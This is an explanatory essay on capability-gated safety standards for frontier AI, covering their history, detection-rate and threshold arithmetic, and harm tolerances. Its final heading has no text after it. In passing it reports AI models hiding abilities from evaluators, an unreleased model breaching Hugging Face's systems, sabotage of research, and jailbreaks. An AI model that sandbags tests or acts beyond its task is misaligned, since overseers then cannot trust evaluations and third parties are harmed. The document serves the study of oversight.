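# Designing safety standards that reliably flag unsafe frontier AI systems

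## How capability-gated safety standards work

A capability-gated safety standard requires developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to have specified safeguards in place before they further train, use or release a system that has a specified dangerous capability. Many writers call such a rule an if-then commitment. It applies to frontier AI systems, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence, and covers severe harms such as a biological weapons attack or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Anthropic calls its standard a responsible scaling policy (RSP), while OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. "Frontier safety framework" is also the general name for such documents.

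The rule is conditional because nobody can list a new model's abilities before training it. Added computing power improves models fairly predictably overall, but developers cannot forecast when particular skills, including dangerous ones, will appear. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive compared this to a world where any new model of car might acquire a dangerous power, such as supersonic speed, that nobody had designed into it (Amodei, 2023). While a standard for ordinary cars can specify the brakes in advance, a standard for frontier models has to specify what developers will look for and what they must do if they find it.

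### The parts of a standard

A capability-gated safety standard starts from a feared harm. In version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) considered thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model. Based on the harm, the standard sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model could help cause that harm unless somebody adds protection. It then needs a test that shows whether a model is near the threshold, and a list of the safeguards that a model beyond it requires. Somebody has to read the results and decide whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards suffice. Finally, the standard must specify what the developer has to hold back or stop if the safeguards are missing. Otherwise, a developer could confirm that a model was dangerous and carry on.

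Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, worked through the example of a mass-casualty attack with a chemical or biological weapon in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of those would want to. But an expert might be able to coach a novice remotely by exchanging messages, pictures and video. Karnofsky treats this as a hypothesis that researchers were still checking. If it is right, a model that could replace the expert would provide an adviser to everyone with access to it.

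Karnofsky's capability threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively until that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the notes, he describes someone who probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep experience in the field. A "substantial chance" might mean more than 10 percent. He doesn't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic. Such details matter because two developers could agree that "helps with bioweapons" is the line and still disagree about which models cross it.

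The ideal test would give a group of such people the model and some basic equipment, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Nobody can run it, for obvious reasons, so evaluators fall back on substitutes:

- Participants attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous agent.
- A human expert plays the part of a future model over a chat channel. This shows where novices get stuck, and evaluators can turn the transcripts into automated questions.
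- The model answers written questions on chemistry and biology, which is the quickest option and the most common.

The cheap tests set tasks easier than the real one, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to make a good weapons adviser, but a good result is much weaker evidence that a model would make one. Karnofsky therefore wants developers to act when results suggest that the threshold is near, without waiting for clear proof. In 2024 he thought that even the best models probably fell short of it, but that judgement is now dated. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, cites a later finding by OpenAI that some of its models, before it added safeguards, were on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

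Two safeguards follow, one for each way an attacker could get the advice. A user might "jailbreak" the model by finding wording that gets past its trained refusals, so the developer may deploy it only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined attempt. A thief might instead copy the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and then train the refusals away. The developer may therefore store the weights only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A "red team" of specialists checks the first safeguard by attacking it and approves it only if the attack fails. For the second, Karnofsky points to guidelines from the research organisation RAND on the security needed against different kinds of attacker.

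A developer that cannot provide both safeguards should not deploy or store the model. Since a company is unlikely to spend heavily on training a model it would have to delete, this probably means halting development at the first warning signs.

Anthropic's 2023 policy is one example of how a company can decide what to do when a test triggers. If the safeguards for the next level already exist, the company switches them on and continues. If they don't, it stops training while staff work out whether the test was too cautious. If it was, they write a better test and amend the policy before resuming. If the model really is close to the threshold, training stays halted until the security measures are ready. If the model has already passed the threshold, the company immediately locks the weights, and senior executives meet to decide whether to delete them. When a model already on sale proves more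 capable than its tests had shown, the company stops supplying new customers and reviews the existing uses.

### Where the standards came from

ARC Evals, the evaluation group that later became METR, developed the idea, with Paul Christiano as a main contributor. Anthropic credited both in its policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) presented the general proposal. It asked each developer to state the limits beyond which scaling would be unsafe, the protections needed, the evaluation procedure, the response if protections lagged, and how outsiders could hold the company to these commitments.

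Part of the appeal was political, because people who expect dangerous models soon and people who think the worry is premature can agree to the same conditional rule. The first group expects its restrictions to take effect, and the second expects it to require little more than some testing. METR did not consider voluntary policies enough to contain the risk, and Amodei described them as a prototype for regulation.

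Anthropic modelled its scheme loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. A chess program would be at level 1. The company placed its Claude 2 model at level 2, and defined level 3 by a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse or by early signs that a model could replicate itself without human help. It promised to define level 4 before training any level 3 model. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the analogy is weak at the upper levels, which describe AI systems that nobody has built, whereas the pathogens at the highest biosafety level exist and have been studied.

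Both documents also allowed exceptions. METR suggested that a developer might keep scaling if its competitors' conduct posed an unacceptable risk and other remedies had failed, as long as it said openly that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly. Some companies have since weakened their pledges through ordinary revisions.

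This kind of standard spread to most of the industry through an intergovernmental summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had accepted the same voluntary commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates alongside the large American developers. Four more companies joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the text, which commits each company to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. A company that cannot keep the risk below its thresholds promises not to develop or deploy the model. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input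 from governments "as appropriate".

Twelve companies had published policies by December 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's count of what they contain: nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. Going by METR's lists, only six policies have all three elements, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon and xAI have thresholds and conditions for halting deployment, but none for halting development. Naver and NVIDIA each describe some kind of halt without a capability threshold to trigger it, and Cohere has none of the three elements.

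The count records only whether an element is present, which is a low standard. It also includes a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Anterola and colleagues add that the thresholds are hard to compare. OpenAI defines its cyber threshold by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the additional harm expected, so the same ability could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

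### Capable and unsafe

A safety standard is meant to catch unsafe systems, meaning those that pose more risk than the standard tolerates with the safeguards actually in place. Capability alone doesn't determine whether a system is unsafe. A model that could design a pathogen may be safe enough on an isolated network with a few vetted users, while a somewhat weaker model may be unsafe if anyone can download it. Anterola and colleagues account for this in their risk model by multiplying the expected harm by a factor for the mode of release. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights, which users can copy and strip of their protections.

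Anthropic drew the same distinction in 2023 by assessing models in two ways. The capability threshold is based on a model's underlying knowledge and ability. Trained refusals don't count, because someone who stole the model could almost certainly remove them for less than 1 percent of the cost of training. The red-team exercise before deployment then tests whether the model can do harm under realistic conditions, with refusals and misuse detection switched on. A model that crosses the threshold but passes the exercise is capable but, as far as anyone can tell, not unsafe.

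The safeguards a model needs also depend on defences in the outside world. Karnofsky notes that tight control over materials and technologies such as DNA synthesis might make a weapon infeasible even for someone with expert advice. Anthropic's policy accordingly allowed a model to return to a lower safety level if biological or cyber defences improved. A competitor's release of an equally dangerous model was not an acceptable reason to lower the level, because Anthropic thought that allowing this would start a race to the bottom.

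A model's risk also depends on how it tends to behave. An AI agent with access to tools can do damage that no user asked for, as happened in July 2026 when an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two models with equal hacking skill may differ greatly in whether they stay within the task. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published four months after the breach, describes a requirement for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour (roughly, behaviour that matches what the developer intends) throughout training, and a review at each stage of whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines its risk tiers by capabilities but lets companies add "propensities".

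The best reason to gate safety standards on capability is that a model that cannot give useful weapons advice will not give it to a jailbreaker or a thief, however poor the safeguards. Safe behaviour is much harder to establish than inability. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it was generally not possible to produce affirmative evidence of a model's safety. This argument weakens as models improve, because once most frontier models have the dangerous ability, safety depends almost entirely on the safeguards and on how the models behave.

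### Two ways to be wrong

A standard can miss an unsafe system or flag a safe one. A flag means a finding that obliges the developer to add safeguards, hold back or stop. A miss can come from a test that fails to bring out what the model can do, from safeguards weaker than they looked, or from a danger that nobody listed. A false alarm can come from a threshold set well below the real danger, or from a model that has memorised the answers to a test without being able to do the work. METR conceded at the outset that nobody could be sure of building measures that caught the warning signs without constant false alarms. A miss is the more serious error because it could end in the catastrophe that the standard exists to prevent, while a false alarm uses up time and money and delays some benefits.

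When a developer can't tell whether a model has reached a capability threshold, it can choose whether to risk a false alarm or a missed danger. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model at the High level, and during development as well for one at the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company concluded it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, a model in development, and paused all work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI stressed that the assessment was preliminary, and the pause would be a false alarm if Astra proved less capable. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said the same month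 that it was rewriting the framework, so the 2025 levels may not last.

### Standards, pauses and pacing

A pause, or moratorium, halts the training or release of frontier models without waiting for a test result on a particular system. A capability-gated standard can also lead to a halt, and METR envisaged an indefinite one for a very dangerous ability, but the halt depends on what the tests find and ends when the safeguards are ready. The essay *RSPs are pauses done right* calls this approach "evaluation-gated scaling". METR edited its proposal in October 2023 after readers worried that it seemed to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause that the world could achieve globally and reliably. Opinions within METR varied on this question.

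Pacing means slowing frontier development, or limiting its rate, without stopping it, but in practice the word is used more broadly. OpenAI says it is "pacing" its models, and its examples are pausing internal training and holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet the company's safety standards. A capability-gated standard already requires a developer to hold back a model until it meets the standard. A limit on pace in the stricter sense would bind a developer even if all its models had passed their tests.

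## Calculating how often a standard would catch an unsafe system

A capability-gated standard separates systems that need action from those that don't, so its errors can be counted like those of a medical screening test. The detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share of unsafe systems that the standard flags. The false alarm rate is the share of safe systems that it flags.

Suppose developers build 100 systems, of which 5 are unsafe, and the standard has a detection rate of 95 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent. On average, it flags 4.75 of the unsafe systems (5 × 0.95) and 9.5 of the safe ones (95 × 0.10), so two in three flags are false even though the detector is good. A flag is still informative because it raises the chance that a system is unsafe from 5 percent to 33 percent, while an unflagged system has a 0.3 percent chance of being unsafe. If a developer's first five flags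 all prove false, that doesn't show the standard is badly made, since in this example it would happen about 13 percent of the time.

The share of flags that are true depends heavily on how common unsafe systems are. If p is the proportion of systems that are unsafe, t the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, that share is

pt / [pt + (1 − p)f]

*Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, applies this to a detector that flags 95 percent of AI-written essays and 5 percent of human ones. Only about 16 percent of its flags are right when one essay in 100 is AI-written, compared with 95 percent when half are. For AI safety standards, p should rise as more models acquire dangerous abilities. If 30 systems in 100 were unsafe instead of 5, 80 percent of the flags in the first example would be right. False alarms will therefore be most noticeable in a standard's early years,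 when companies and governments are deciding whether to trust it.

A high detection rate alone doesn't show that a standard works, because anyone can reach 100 percent by flagging every system. This can distort published scores. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues examined a benchmark that asks models to judge whether records of AI agents at work are unsafe. Answering "unsafe" every time scored 0.690 on its main measure, which beat five of the 21 real models. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a clean result is weaker evidence of safety when the false alarm rate is higher. If a test draws harmful output from 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones, a clean result divides the odds that a system is unsafe by nine. If the rate for safe systems is 85 percent instead, it divides the odds by only 1.5.

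Lowering a test's cut-off raises both the share of unsafe systems it catches and the share of safe systems it wrongly flags. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) measured this with human auditors, who estimated the probability that each of 104 research assignments contained sabotage.

| Auditors flag when their stated probability is at least | Sabotaged assignments flagged (of 55) | Benign assignments flagged (of 49) |
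|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45 (82%) | 36 (73%) |
| 50% | 30 (55%) | 17 (35%) |
| 70% | 12 (22%) | 10 (20%) |
| 90% | 2 (4%) | 0 |

None of these cut-offs gives high detection with few false alarms, because the test barely distinguishes assignments that contain sabotage from those that don't. If 1 percent of 10,000 assignments contained sabotage and the auditors behaved in the same way, they would correctly flag about 55 assignments and wrongly flag about 3,435 at the 50 percent cut-off.

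### Detection as a chain

Several things have to go right before a standard catches an unsafe system. It needs a threshold that covers the harm, the test has to reveal the ability, somebody has to read the result as a crossing, and the decision-maker has to act. If these happen with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the standard catches

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.58

or 58 percent of unsafe systems. Of the five in the first example, about two would get through.

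A perfect test would raise the chance of catching an unsafe system only to 73 percent, because the other three steps would still fail as often as before. Four equally reliable steps would each have to work 98.7 percent of the time to raise that chance to 95 percent.

Multiplying the figures gives the exact probability only if each one is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps succeeded. Figures from separate studies may be too high. Staff may recognise a crossed threshold 90 percent of the time when the results are clear, but less often when a system shows its ability only weakly, because those results are easier to dismiss.

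The probabilities are illustrative, but there is evidence that each step can fail. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that unexpected capabilities and tendencies are often discovered only after a system is developed and released. A standard may have no threshold for a capability nobody expected. Even when the harm is familiar, the test may leave out the prompts that would elicit it. The same document describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to users who asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after release. It concludes that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

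It is difficult to tell whether a numerical result crosses a threshold defined in words. For example, an older version of Anthropic's policy set its cyber threshold at the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company 25 percent for quantitative definition. It found a precise figure only in the upper threshold for automated AI research, and no indication of how Anthropic would measure it.

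*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes how a company under a tight deadline might dismiss early warnings as false positives and put its remaining effort into justifying the dismissal. False alarms make this more tempting. If two flags in three are false, a manager who dismisses one will usually be right, but such dismissals will still lower the detection rate because one flag in three is real.

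### What a second test adds

The testing step is the weakest in the example, so a developer might add another test and flag a system if either test reveals the ability. Suppose each test misses 20 percent of the unsafe systems that the standard covers. If the misses are independent, both tests miss only 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2), and the whole chain catches 70 percent. If both tests miss exactly the same systems, the chain still catches 58 percent.

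Real tests probably fall somewhere in between. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a model of this from reliability engineering and apply it to audits of AI agents. Let g be the probability of a common cause that makes every test miss, and q the probability that a test misses on its own account when there is no common cause. A single test then misses with probability g + (1 − g)q, and k tests all miss with probability

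g + (1 − g)qᵏ

Engineers call the common-cause share of a single test's misses the beta factor. If it is one half here, g is 0.10 and q is about 0.11.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both tests miss | Whole chain catches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 70% |
| Half | 11% | 65% |
| All | 20% | 58% |

Adding more tests reduces qᵏ but does not change g. If half the misses are shared, even a hundred tests would miss 10 percent of the unsafe systems, barely fewer than two tests would miss.

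Having different people write the checks does not guarantee that their misses are independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than independence would predict. Later theorists attributed this to some inputs being hard for everybody. AI graders have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI models provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1 percent), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

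Choosing graders from different developers should reduce shared errors, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among models from the same developer. But it also found more overlap among more accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as capability rises. A panel's errors may therefore overlap more once all its graders have been replaced with newer models.

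A model that can tell when it is being tested creates a worse common cause. Kaur considers a model that adopts a single strategy, such as hiding an ability, whenever it infers that it is under evaluation. All its test results then depend on that strategy, so adding tests does little to reveal what the strategy hides. Even tests as different as a written quiz and a laboratory trial may miss the same deception.

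A second test also adds false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 10 percent of safe systems and these errors are independent, flagging a system when either test does gives a false alarm rate of 19 percent, or about 18 of the 95 safe systems. Requiring both tests to flag a system would cut this rate to 1 percent, but if each test independently detects 80 percent of dangerous abilities, both would detect only 64 percent of them. Requiring both is therefore a poor rule when missing an unsafe system is worse than flagging a safe one.

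### Where to set the cut-off

How much costlier it is determines how suspicious a developer should be before raising a flag. Let P be the probability that a system is unsafe, given the evidence so far. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Flagging a system has an expected cost of (1 − P)F, because the flag is a mistake only if the system is safe. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of PM. The developer should flag when PM is greater than (1 − P)F, which rearranges to

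P > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 100 times worse than a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/101, or about 1 percent.

Doctors use the same rule. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 percent. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since 1/(1 + 4) is 0.2. The threshold in a safety standard likewise implies how bad a miss is considered relative to a false alarm. A company that acts only when it thinks a system is more likely than not to be unsafe is treating a miss as no worse than a false alarm.

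In the first example, 5 percent of systems are unsafe, so every system is above the 1 percent cut-off before testing begins, and the purpose of the test is to clear systems that would otherwise need a flag. A test that detects 95 percent of unsafe systems can do this, because the chance that an unflagged system is unsafe falls to 0.3 percent. In the weaker chain, the decision-maker relies on coverage, testing and reading, which together find 65 percent of unsafe systems. A clean result then leaves a chance of about 2 percent, so the developer would have to flag the system anyway. With this prevalence and false alarm rate, a clean result can clear a system only if the steps before the decision together find more than about 83 percent of unsafe systems.

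Kaur reaches the same rule using odds. If someone starts from even odds that a system is unsafe and regards a miss as 100 times worse than a false alarm, the evidence has to reduce those odds by a factor of at least 100. Each clean run of the test described earlier, with rates of 90 and 10 percent, divides the odds by nine, so they would need three independent clean runs.

The derivation assumes that a flag prevents all of the harm, and that M already subtracts the losses the flag would have caused. It also ignores who bears the losses. A false alarm takes up the developer's time and reduces its sales, while most of the harm from a miss falls on other people, so a company that counts only its own losses will choose a higher cut-off than the public would want.

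No one knows how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, either. If a miss could mean thousands of deaths and a false alarm means a few weeks' delay, a ratio of 100 may be far too low. At a ratio of 10,000, the cut-off is about 0.01 percent, and the tests described above could clear almost no frontier system. A flag that only requires the developer to test again has a much smaller F than one that stops a training run, so much weaker evidence can justify it.

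### When tests fall behind the systems

So far the detection rate has been a single number, but a test may catch a system far beyond a threshold easily and still miss one just past it. Bova and colleagues built a model in which detection depends on how dangerous a system has become.

The model places danger on a single scale, y, and assumes that evaluators can order their tests along it. The function r(y) is the tests' sensitivity around level y, per unit of danger, so the chance that tests in a narrow strip of the scale detect something is roughly r(y) times the strip's width. Sensitivity is high where evaluators have many good tests and zero where they have none.

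Evaluators then take the highest danger that any test detects as their estimate. Tests for dangers above the system's true level always fail in the model, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. It ends up at some level ŷ or below only if all the tests between ŷ and the true level miss. Multiplying the chances of a miss across all the narrow strips in between gives

Probability that the estimate is ŷ or lower = exp(−A)

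where A is the area under r between ŷ and the true level. More tests, or better ones, make the area larger and a big underestimate less likely.

The bias of the estimate is its average value minus the true danger. If the sensitivity is a constant, k, the average estimate falls short of the true danger by only a small amount at first, because a system near the bottom of the scale has little danger to miss. This shortfall grows with capability and levels off at 1/k. If sensitivity falls at higher levels, the shortfall starts growing again. Evaluators who have tracked danger closely for years could then begin to underestimate it badly without seeing any change in their results.

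Detecting a crossing works the same way. For a threshold y\*, at least one test between y\* and the system's true level has to succeed, so

Probability of detecting the crossing = 1 − exp(−B)

where B is the area under r between y\* and the true level. For a system exactly at the threshold, this probability is zero. It rises only as the system goes further past.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a danger scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. Their figures correspond to sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 per unit of danger. If danger rises by one unit per time step, the more sensitive tests detect the crossing after 0.5 steps on average. The less sensitive tests have a chance of just under 10 percent of missing it over the whole range, and take about 1.5 steps on average when they do detect it. Under the formula, the chance of detection reaches 95 percent with the more sensitive tests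 once a system is 1.5 units past the threshold. With the less sensitive tests, the system must be 6 units past it, which is beyond the end of the scale.

Next, the authors suppose that nobody has built good tests for the higher levels of danger, so sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. The chance of missing the crossing rises to about 10 percent for the set of tests that was initially better and 40 percent for the other set. If the threshold itself lies in the poorly tested region, both sets miss the crossing more than 80 percent of the time. Detecting that a system has crossed a threshold requires tests above it, because tests below it can show only that systems are approaching.

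Concentrating all testing above the threshold also has a drawback, because evaluators would have little warning that systems were approaching it, and governments and companies would have less time to prepare. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a fixed testing budget between dangers near the current frontier and more severe ones. They also warn that competition may reduce spending on new tests just as systems outgrow the old ones. This lag between systems and tests is one reason for a safety margin, which sets the trigger for action below the dangerous level.

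The model depends on three strong assumptions. The first is that danger has a single scale, although a system could be poor at biology and excellent at hacking, or become dangerous through a combination of moderate skills. The second is that tests never give false alarms. If they did, taking the highest result would be risky, because one spurious success could set the whole estimate. The third is that misses at different levels are independent. If there were a 10 percent chance that a system was hiding its abilities from every test, the misses would be correlated, and the chance of detection could never exceed 90 percent, however large the area under r.

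The paper acknowledges that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. It looked at evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, but could not convert the results into values of r(y). The model is therefore useful for seeing where gaps in testing do the most damage, but it can't be used to calculate the detection rate of an actual standard.

### How many unsafe systems it takes to check

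Measuring a standard's detection rate directly would require a set of systems already known to be unsafe. If the standard detected only 80 percent of unsafe systems, the chance that it would flag all n systems in the set would be 0.8ⁿ. That chance falls below 5 percent at n = 14, so the standard must flag 14 out of 14 to show, at 95 percent confidence, that it detects at least 80 percent of unsafe systems. Showing 95 percent detection requires 59 out of 59, and showing 99 percent requires 299 out of 299. If the standard misses one system, the number required rises from 14 to 22 for 80 percent detection, and from 59 to 93 for 95 percent.

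Under a shortcut called the rule of three, if no misses occur in n cases, the miss rate is probably below 3/n. What that rate measures depends on which cases are counted. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental health chatbot, applied the rule to a random sample of 600 conversations that clinicians reviewed. This gives an upper limit of 0.5 percent for the share of all conversations in which the chatbot failed to offer crisis resources to someone who needed them. If only 1 percent of users needed such help, the chatbot could have failed half of them and still been within that limit. Similarly, a company's record of releasing 50 models without disaster is little evidence that it can detect unsafe models unless some of the 50 were unsafe.

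Fifty-nine unsafe frontier systems would be hard to find. If one appeared every month, collecting them would take nearly five years, and by then both the tests and the models would have changed. The collection would also leave out systems that nobody has recognised as unsafe, which are the most useful for measuring misses. Many of the systems collected would be closely related. Kaur describes a standard correction for related test prompts that applies equally to related models. For families of ten with a modest correlation of 0.1, it divides the number of cases by 1.9, so 59 systems would count as about 31.

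Researchers can instead build models whose abilities they know, which Kaur calls positive controls. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build these models but almost never report how often their tests detect the known abilities. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much to trust a clean result.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Performance with the password shows that a model has the ability, and evaluators who don't have the password can try to find that ability by other means. A few good demonstrations of the task were often enough to bring it out, but the researchers warn that this may fail when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people giving the demonstrations.

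Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used similar models in a blind trial. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and another team tried to identify which ones did. In the first phase, the evaluators caught one of the two and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. In the second phase, when they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. The first team had deliberately made the trial hard by giving the harmless models odd behaviors to cause false alarms. The researchers also say the trial was far too small to give a detection rate. Catching one of two such models is statistically compatible with a rate anywhere from 1 to 99 percent.

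Building more test models would increase the sample size but would not ensure that the models resemble real unsafe systems. The way researchers train a test model can affect how easy its planted behaviour is to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that training had damaged some published test models in ways other than planting the behaviour. They retrained 80 models by a gentler method that kept the planted behaviour. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more a tool for reading internal activity tended to improve at finding the behaviour. Other training methods left telltale traces that could make detection artificially easy. A detection rate measured on test models might therefore be too low or too high for real systems.

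A model that researchers trained to hide an ability may also be easier to unlock than one that hides an ability without such training, a possibility Taylor and colleagues raise about their own results. Because researchers can plant only abilities they have thought of, they can't use test models to measure how often a standard lacks a threshold for the harm a system could cause.

Experiments could measure more of the chain from testing a model to reading the results and acting on them than they usually do. In most experiments, the evaluators know they are taking part in an exercise, and nobody has to delay a product when they find something. A developer could let an outside body slip unlabelled test models into its ordinary evaluations, then record whether staff reported that a model had crossed a threshold and whether managers ordered a halt. Fourteen successes in a row would be meaningful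 evidence about how well the whole chain works, at least for the kinds of ability the outside body had planted.

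## Deriving danger thresholds from the harm they should prevent

A standard with thresholds in the wrong place will miss unsafe systems, however good its tests are. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit the harm itself. A risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a certain attack by more than a stated number of percentage points. The public cares about risk, but estimates of it are unreliable, while evaluators can test capabilities fairly directly. The paper therefore recommends that companies choose a risk threshold first, use it to set the capability threshold, and then rely mainly on the capability threshold.

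In 2024, researchers found that companies mostly considered whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid little attention to how likely the harm was. This can set a threshold too low, because attackers may lack access to the model or defences may stop them. It could also set one too high, if a modest ability does a lot of damage because many people use it.

### How much harm to tolerate

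Regulators in other industries have already set numerical limits on risk. According to Koessler and colleagues, American aviation rules allow a failure that prevents safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries also have a middle band, in which operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

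Tolerances vary much more for accidents that kill many people at once. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Scaling*, cite a survey in which the highest tolerated frequency of events with at least 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. They tentatively suggest that AI companies choose a figure in this range for their most dangerous tier of models, and a figure 100 times lower for the tier below.

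These numbers mean little unless the standard also specifies which harms they cover. American regulators used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three rocket launch hazards, then replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which hardly changed the total. But if an AI company applied one limit separately to each of ten attack scenarios, it would tolerate up to ten times as much risk as the limit seems to allow. The period matters too. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month window would suit a company's planning but could miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

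California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a catastrophic risk by its severity, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A risk threshold also needs a maximum acceptable probability, which these figures don't include. For example, tolerating a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $1 billion incident means accepting an expected loss of $100,000 a year. Tolerating an expected loss of $1 billion a year would be like accepting one such incident every year.

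The companies are generally concerned with larger disasters, such as the thousands of deaths in Anthropic's 2023 policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and leaves SB 53's definition to separate compliance documents. A model that could help someone kill 60 people might therefore meet the law's definition without reaching the company's own threshold.

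### From a tolerance to a test score

Once a developer has chosen a tolerance, it needs to estimate how much harm a model would add. Anterola and colleagues start with the expected harm from each route an attacker could take:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI and subtract the second figure from the first to exclude crimes that would have happened anyway. They add up the differences for all the routes to get the harm that AI adds, then apply their multiplier for the mode of release.

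An example with invented numbers shows how this leads to a capability threshold. Suppose society will tolerate $20 million a year in added harm from a hacking model. Without AI, criminals try to cause a regional power cut 40 times a year. They succeed 1 percent of the time and do $100 million of damage per success, so the expected harm is $40 million a year. They also try to steal customer data 1,000 times a year, succeed 5 percent of the time and do $1 million of damage per success, for an expected harm of $50 million a year. Experts then estimate what would happen if the public had a model that passed a given share of a hacking test.

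| Share of test passed | Power cuts | Data theft | Total added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44 attempts, 1.1% succeed: $8.4m added | 1,050 attempts, 5.2% succeed: $4.6m added | $13.0m |
| 30% | 46 attempts, 1.2% succeed: $15.2m added | 1,100 attempts, 5.5% succeed: $10.5m added | $25.7m |
| 40% | 50 attempts, 1.5% succeed: $35.0m added | 1,200 attempts, 6% succeed: $22.0m added | $57.0m |

The capability threshold belongs between 20 and 30 percent. At 30 percent, neither scenario exceeds the tolerance by itself, but together they do, so a developer that checked them separately would miss this.

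A model that scores 40 percent can still be safe if its safeguards reduce the harm enough. If vetting customers cut the added harm by 90 percent, the harm would fall from $57 million with public access to $5.7 million. To stay within the $20 million limit, the safeguards must reduce the harm to at most 35 percent of the public-access figure (20/57).

The threshold is sensitive to the inputs. If a power cut did $200 million of damage instead of $100 million, a model scoring 20 percent would add $21.4 million, and the threshold would have to be lower. The hardest part is estimating how a test score translates into attempts and successes, because the score alone doesn't show how many criminals would use the model or how well.

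### The cyber calculation

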